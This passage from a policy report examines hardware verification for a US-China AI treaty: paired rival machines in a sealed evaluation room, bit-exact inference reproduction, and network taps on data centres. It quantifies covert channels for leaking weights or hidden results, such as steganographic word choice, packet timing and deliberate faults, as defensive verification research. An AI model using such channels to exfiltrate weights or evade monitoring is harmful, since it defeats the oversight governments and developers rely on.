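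Such exchanges could still help prepare for joint hardware. Engineers could review OpenTitan's published design together, or try to break a prototype enclosure, without either government promising to use it. Keeping export controls off the agenda would become awkward only when they wanted to put American accelerators in the enclosure. Who attends also matters. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a 2024 US-China meeting on AI in Geneva where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade.

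China may also feel less need for a shared enclave because its developers publish the weights of most of their models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that the two countries should begin with such models, since anyone can download and test them without "blind trust or specialized infrastructure". This works well for models that are already public, but nobody can recall published weights. A US institute worried about pathogen design would therefore want to test a Chinese laboratory's model before release, while the weights were still secret.

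## Proposals in which each state relies only on its own chips

Both states would still have to trust a jointly designed guarantee processor. In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, argues that researchers should give very low priority to building processors that two rivals can both rely on. Cankaya proposes instead that each state bring a machine it trusts. Both machines would do the same work, and a result would be released only if their outputs matched.

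The case against a shared chip rests partly on the risk of hardware trojans and on the failure of shared electronics in nuclear arms control. Cankaya adds that the problem starts before any data reach the processor, because light arriving on an optical fibre must first pass through a transceiver, which contains its own complicated signal-processing chip. Securing such chips for one country's security agencies already takes years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. These arguments are stronger against large AI accelerators than against a small 40-nanometre chip that both sides can photograph.

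### Two machines in one room

Cankaya designed the evaluation room to re-run samples of a data centre's past work and check them against what its owner declared. The room could also be used in this report's running example, with an American machine and a Chinese machine sealed inside it in Shanghai. The Chinese laboratory's weights and the US institute's questions would come in over optical fibre, and a splitter would copy each signal into both machines. Each machine would then run the agreed test and output "pass" or "fail".

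Each machine then receives a copy of the other's verdict. If the two match, the verdict leaves the room and both governments see it. If they differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

This comparison guards against both leaks and forgeries. If the American machine's output contained part of the weights, it would not match the verdict the Chinese machine had computed independently. If the Chinese machine reported a false "pass", that would not match the American machine's verdict. To forge a result, a cheat would have to corrupt both machines in the same way, but either state could block a result by making its own machine give a different verdict.

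Under Cankaya's strict standard, a state should trust only chips that it has made and assembled at home. Nvidia's H200, made in Taiwan, would fail that standard even for the United States. The proposed workaround is to split each side's machine in two. A small, domestically made "instructor" chip gives work to a fast "executor", which the state does not have to trust, and checks the results. When the task is to confirm an answer that the prover has already declared, the instructor withholds that answer so the executor can't copy it.

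A new evaluation has no declared answer to withhold, so each side's result has to be checked against the other's. The two executors should be different makes, because two Nvidia chips with the same hidden function could produce the same wrong score.

If each state relied only on its own chips, the United States would not have to buy Huawei hardware and China would not have to rely on Nvidia's. An American machine in Shanghai would still need a US export licence.

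### Splitters, one-way links and re-sent light

The two sides must trust some of the same parts, but those parts contain no logic. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can check it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap, so either side can remove one at any time and take it to a laboratory.

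A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The prover can put splitters on both sides of the isolator and watch for any light travelling the wrong way.

The American transmitter could leak information by hiding a second message in slight changes of wavelength or timing, and the Chinese side could miss it while reading the word "pass" on the fibre. The signal therefore goes through Chinese equipment before it leaves. A detector turns the light into electrical bits, and a Chinese laser sends those bits out again as new light, at a fixed or random moment. The new light does not carry the original changes in wavelength, and its new timing removes any message hidden in the original timing.

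This creates a new risk for the American side, because the Chinese equipment could change "fail" to "pass". To detect this, another splitter sends a copy of the new light back to the American machine, which compares the copy with what it sent. But a machine sealed in a room in Shanghai may have no safe way to report a difference, and Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems. A digital signature on the verdict would help, since the Chinese equipment could not sign an altered verdict. The signature could carry hidden data, however, so the two sides would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

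### Secrets inside the rival's machine

In this design, the American machine holds a full copy of the Chinese weights, and the Chinese machine holds the American questions. Both stay secret only if the room blocks radio signals and faint signals on the power lines, and prevents anyone from carrying out a storage device.

Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such hidden channels in ordinary data centres below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. The evaluation room needs a stricter limit, because even a few leaked bits could matter there. At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but 1,000 test questions of 500 characters each would take little more than an hour, so the questions are much harder to protect. If the questions entered the room only after the weights were fixed, a leak could not help that model pass, but the institute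 would need new questions for the next model.

Neither side could take its machines home afterwards. They could try to wipe the machines by filling the memory with random data and requesting random samples back. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives, but is unsure how to deal with spare storage that nobody can erase. Destroying the machines would be safer, and the room may need only three racks of them.

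A zero-knowledge proof could keep the weights out of the American machine. The laboratory would run the model on its own computers and prove mathematically that the declared model had produced the answers. According to Cankaya, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about nine days on one GPU. If the trend in zkLLM's tests continued, a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long. That delay would be acceptable under a treaty. However, the laboratory would see every question, because it would run the test. Such proofs also normally reveal the model's architecture.

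### Getting different chips to agree

The comparison of verdicts works only if honest machines reach the same answer, and different chips often produce slightly different numbers. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters:

a + (b + c) ≠ (a + b) + c

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured such differences in programs that turn text into lists of numbers. One program's results differed by up to about two ten-millionths between an x86 processor, the type Intel and AMD make, and an Arm processor. In a coarser 8-bit format, results shifted by as much as 0.03 depending on which other texts the computer was processing at the same time. If a language model's two most likely next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and that can change the rest of the answer. A model near the danger threshold could therefore pass on one machine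 and fail on another without any cheating.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that these differences are predictable. Repeated runs on Nvidia GPUs matched to the last bit when they used the same GPU model, weights, software, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Some models stored in compact integer formats were exceptions because their software let parts of the GPU add their results in whatever order they finished.

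Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia GPU, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. For one of the model's two main kinds of building block, the program exactly reproduced the results from four different types of GPU. For the other, more complicated kind, it matched all 71 million intermediate values.

In the evaluation room, the American machine could therefore run the model on Nvidia GPUs while the Chinese machine reproduced the same arithmetic on Chinese processors. The GPUs would lose no speed, because the method only needs a record of their settings. An earlier approach, which forced the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a minimal loss with its own version.

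Most of the cost falls on the machine doing the imitation. For 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations

By Cankaya's figures, one of AMD's largest server processors can sustain about 16 trillion calculations a second, and imitation multiplies the work at least tenfold. The test would then take about a day and a half on one processor. Chinese processors might be slower, but several could share the work.

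So far the method covers only running models, not training them, and only on Nvidia chips. The program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. No equivalent seems to have been published for Huawei's Ascend chips, so for now both sides would have to treat an Nvidia GPU's rounding as the standard, even for a Chinese model.

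Requiring exact agreement also makes it harder to keep the two machines independent. The comparison is secure only if they do not share flaws, and Cankaya warns against sharing much code between them. But both must follow identical rounding rules, so the states may be tempted to share one program. Each state would do better to write its own from a common description.

### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

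The evaluation room can test only the model that the laboratory brings. Cankaya and colleagues propose checking for undeclared work at a declared data centre by placing a network tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, on every line between the data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes all data passing through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must bring the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them has a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, regardless of the total number of records.

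A splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash sent to the verifier, so the prover can recompute it and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The tap also overwrites parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as port numbers. Some of the new values must be random, and neither side may choose them alone, so each side commits to a number before revealing it and the tap combines the two. The tap then releases packets on a fixed schedule.

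Some ways to smuggle out the results of hidden work would remain. The table gives Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimates for them and the time each would take to send a terabyte. The last two estimates assume a data centre with 200,000 GPUs.

| Hidden channel | Estimated limit | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window on a 100-gigabit line | About 130 years |
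| Choice of words in the model's answers | 40 million bits a second | Under 3 days |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Millions of years |

A terabyte is a reasonable size to assume for a stolen model, but the results of hidden work may be much smaller. A page of text could leak through the packet counts in about 13 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues would largely close that channel by fixing the number of packets on each connection.

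The estimate for word choice builds on Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, who studied how an attacker could hide stolen weights in a model's ordinary answers. If the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences, each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits:

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second

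Exact reproduction would shrink this channel greatly, because the verifier could reject any answer that did not match to the last bit.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, puts a limit on hidden information without requiring a perfect match. A device that the verifier controls records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A standard way to measure what is left unexplained is

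U = −Σ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the permitted computation gave to token i. A token predicted with 99 per cent probability adds about 0.014 bits, and one predicted with 50 per cent adds a whole bit. Small numerical differences would raise the total only slightly.

The paper offers three ways to repeat the computation in secret. The prover can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside the prover's enclosure, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. A Chinese laboratory would probably prefer to do the work itself so that its weights stay on its own hardware.

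Neither design exists as working hardware. The ICML paper outlines a plan for a prototype. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one typical data-centre line. Other researchers, however, have built packet-cleaning hardware that is fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

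Even a perfect tap could miss some cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could exaggerate how much computing its declared work needs, for instance by submitting code full of useless calculations that it never runs. It could then use the spare capacity for something else.

### Deliberate faults and honest ones

A machine in the evaluation room can also leak information by failing on purpose. If the American machine gives a wrong answer, no result comes out, and the Americans outside learn something from the missing result. Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

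Over a long series of checks, a cheat can send more than that by choosing which ones fail. Suppose that the machines run 10,000 separate checks and the treaty tolerates ten faults. The pattern of failures can carry

log₂ C(10,000, 10) ≈ 111 bits

or about 11 bits per fault. This is still tiny beside a terabyte of weights, which would need some 72 billion such series. A 256-bit decryption key would need only three, which is one more reason to bring the weights in on a guarded disk. Releasing a single verdict for the whole test would also help, because outsiders would then learn only whether the test had finished.

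Accidental faults are a bigger practical problem, because the states cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and software that handles an unusual case incorrectly. Excusing every mismatch would let a cheating state pass off sabotage as an accident, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants the states to test the system until they know its usual faults and to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the details open.

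If results don't match in a small evaluation room, the obvious first step is to rerun the test. A cosmic ray is very unlikely to flip the same bit twice, so a repeated mismatch would point to a software error, a broken part or sabotage.

### A third machine

If two machines disagree, investigators cannot tell from the results alone which one is wrong. Cankaya therefore recommends at least three machines, one trusted by each rival and one by a third party, all built from separately sourced parts and running different software. If two agree and one does not, investigators can start by examining the one that differs. The mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated, because the two that agree may share a mistake, or the third party may have sided with one of the rivals.

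As with countersigned reports, requiring all three machines to agree makes forgery harder but lets any one party block a result. The third machine also holds another copy of the weights and questions, so the guards have one more device to watch.

Few third countries make a suitable AI accelerator, but the third machine could use ordinary processors if they can reproduce the arithmetic. France's Rhea1 or Japan's planned Monaka might be fast enough for an occasional test. TSMC manufactures both, along with Nvidia's chips, so a third machine built around either would be less independent of the American one than its country of origin suggests.

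### Guards, hidden chips and untested hardware

The proposal replaces much of the chip inspection with physical guarding. Cankaya assumes that people or sensors continuously monitor who enters the building, what they touch, and whether the machines emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. The working paper leaves open how to install the machines securely, supply their power, and build the device that first puts the data onto the fibre. The two machines could partly check that device by comparing hashes of what they received. Three racks are much easier to guard than a data centre, but they would still need guards from both states.

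The scheme cannot reach undeclared chips elsewhere, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude them from their design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A laboratory could run a dangerous model on far fewer than 10,000 chips.

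Nobody appears to have built the evaluation room. The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small, simple chip checks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. The logic of TrustGuard's prototype took only 3,543 lines of code, but everyone has to trust that one chip. Aircraft and spacecraft have long compared the outputs of several computers, mainly to catch accidental failures rather than attacks by an enemy who has studied the system.

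Tests against skilled attackers are just beginning. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces an 18-month project in which one team builds verification hardware and another tries to break it. The first planned design is a security module that starts before the rest of a server and checks the server's firmware. This work would test some useful parts, but not whether two hostile states could keep each other's machines sealed in a room.
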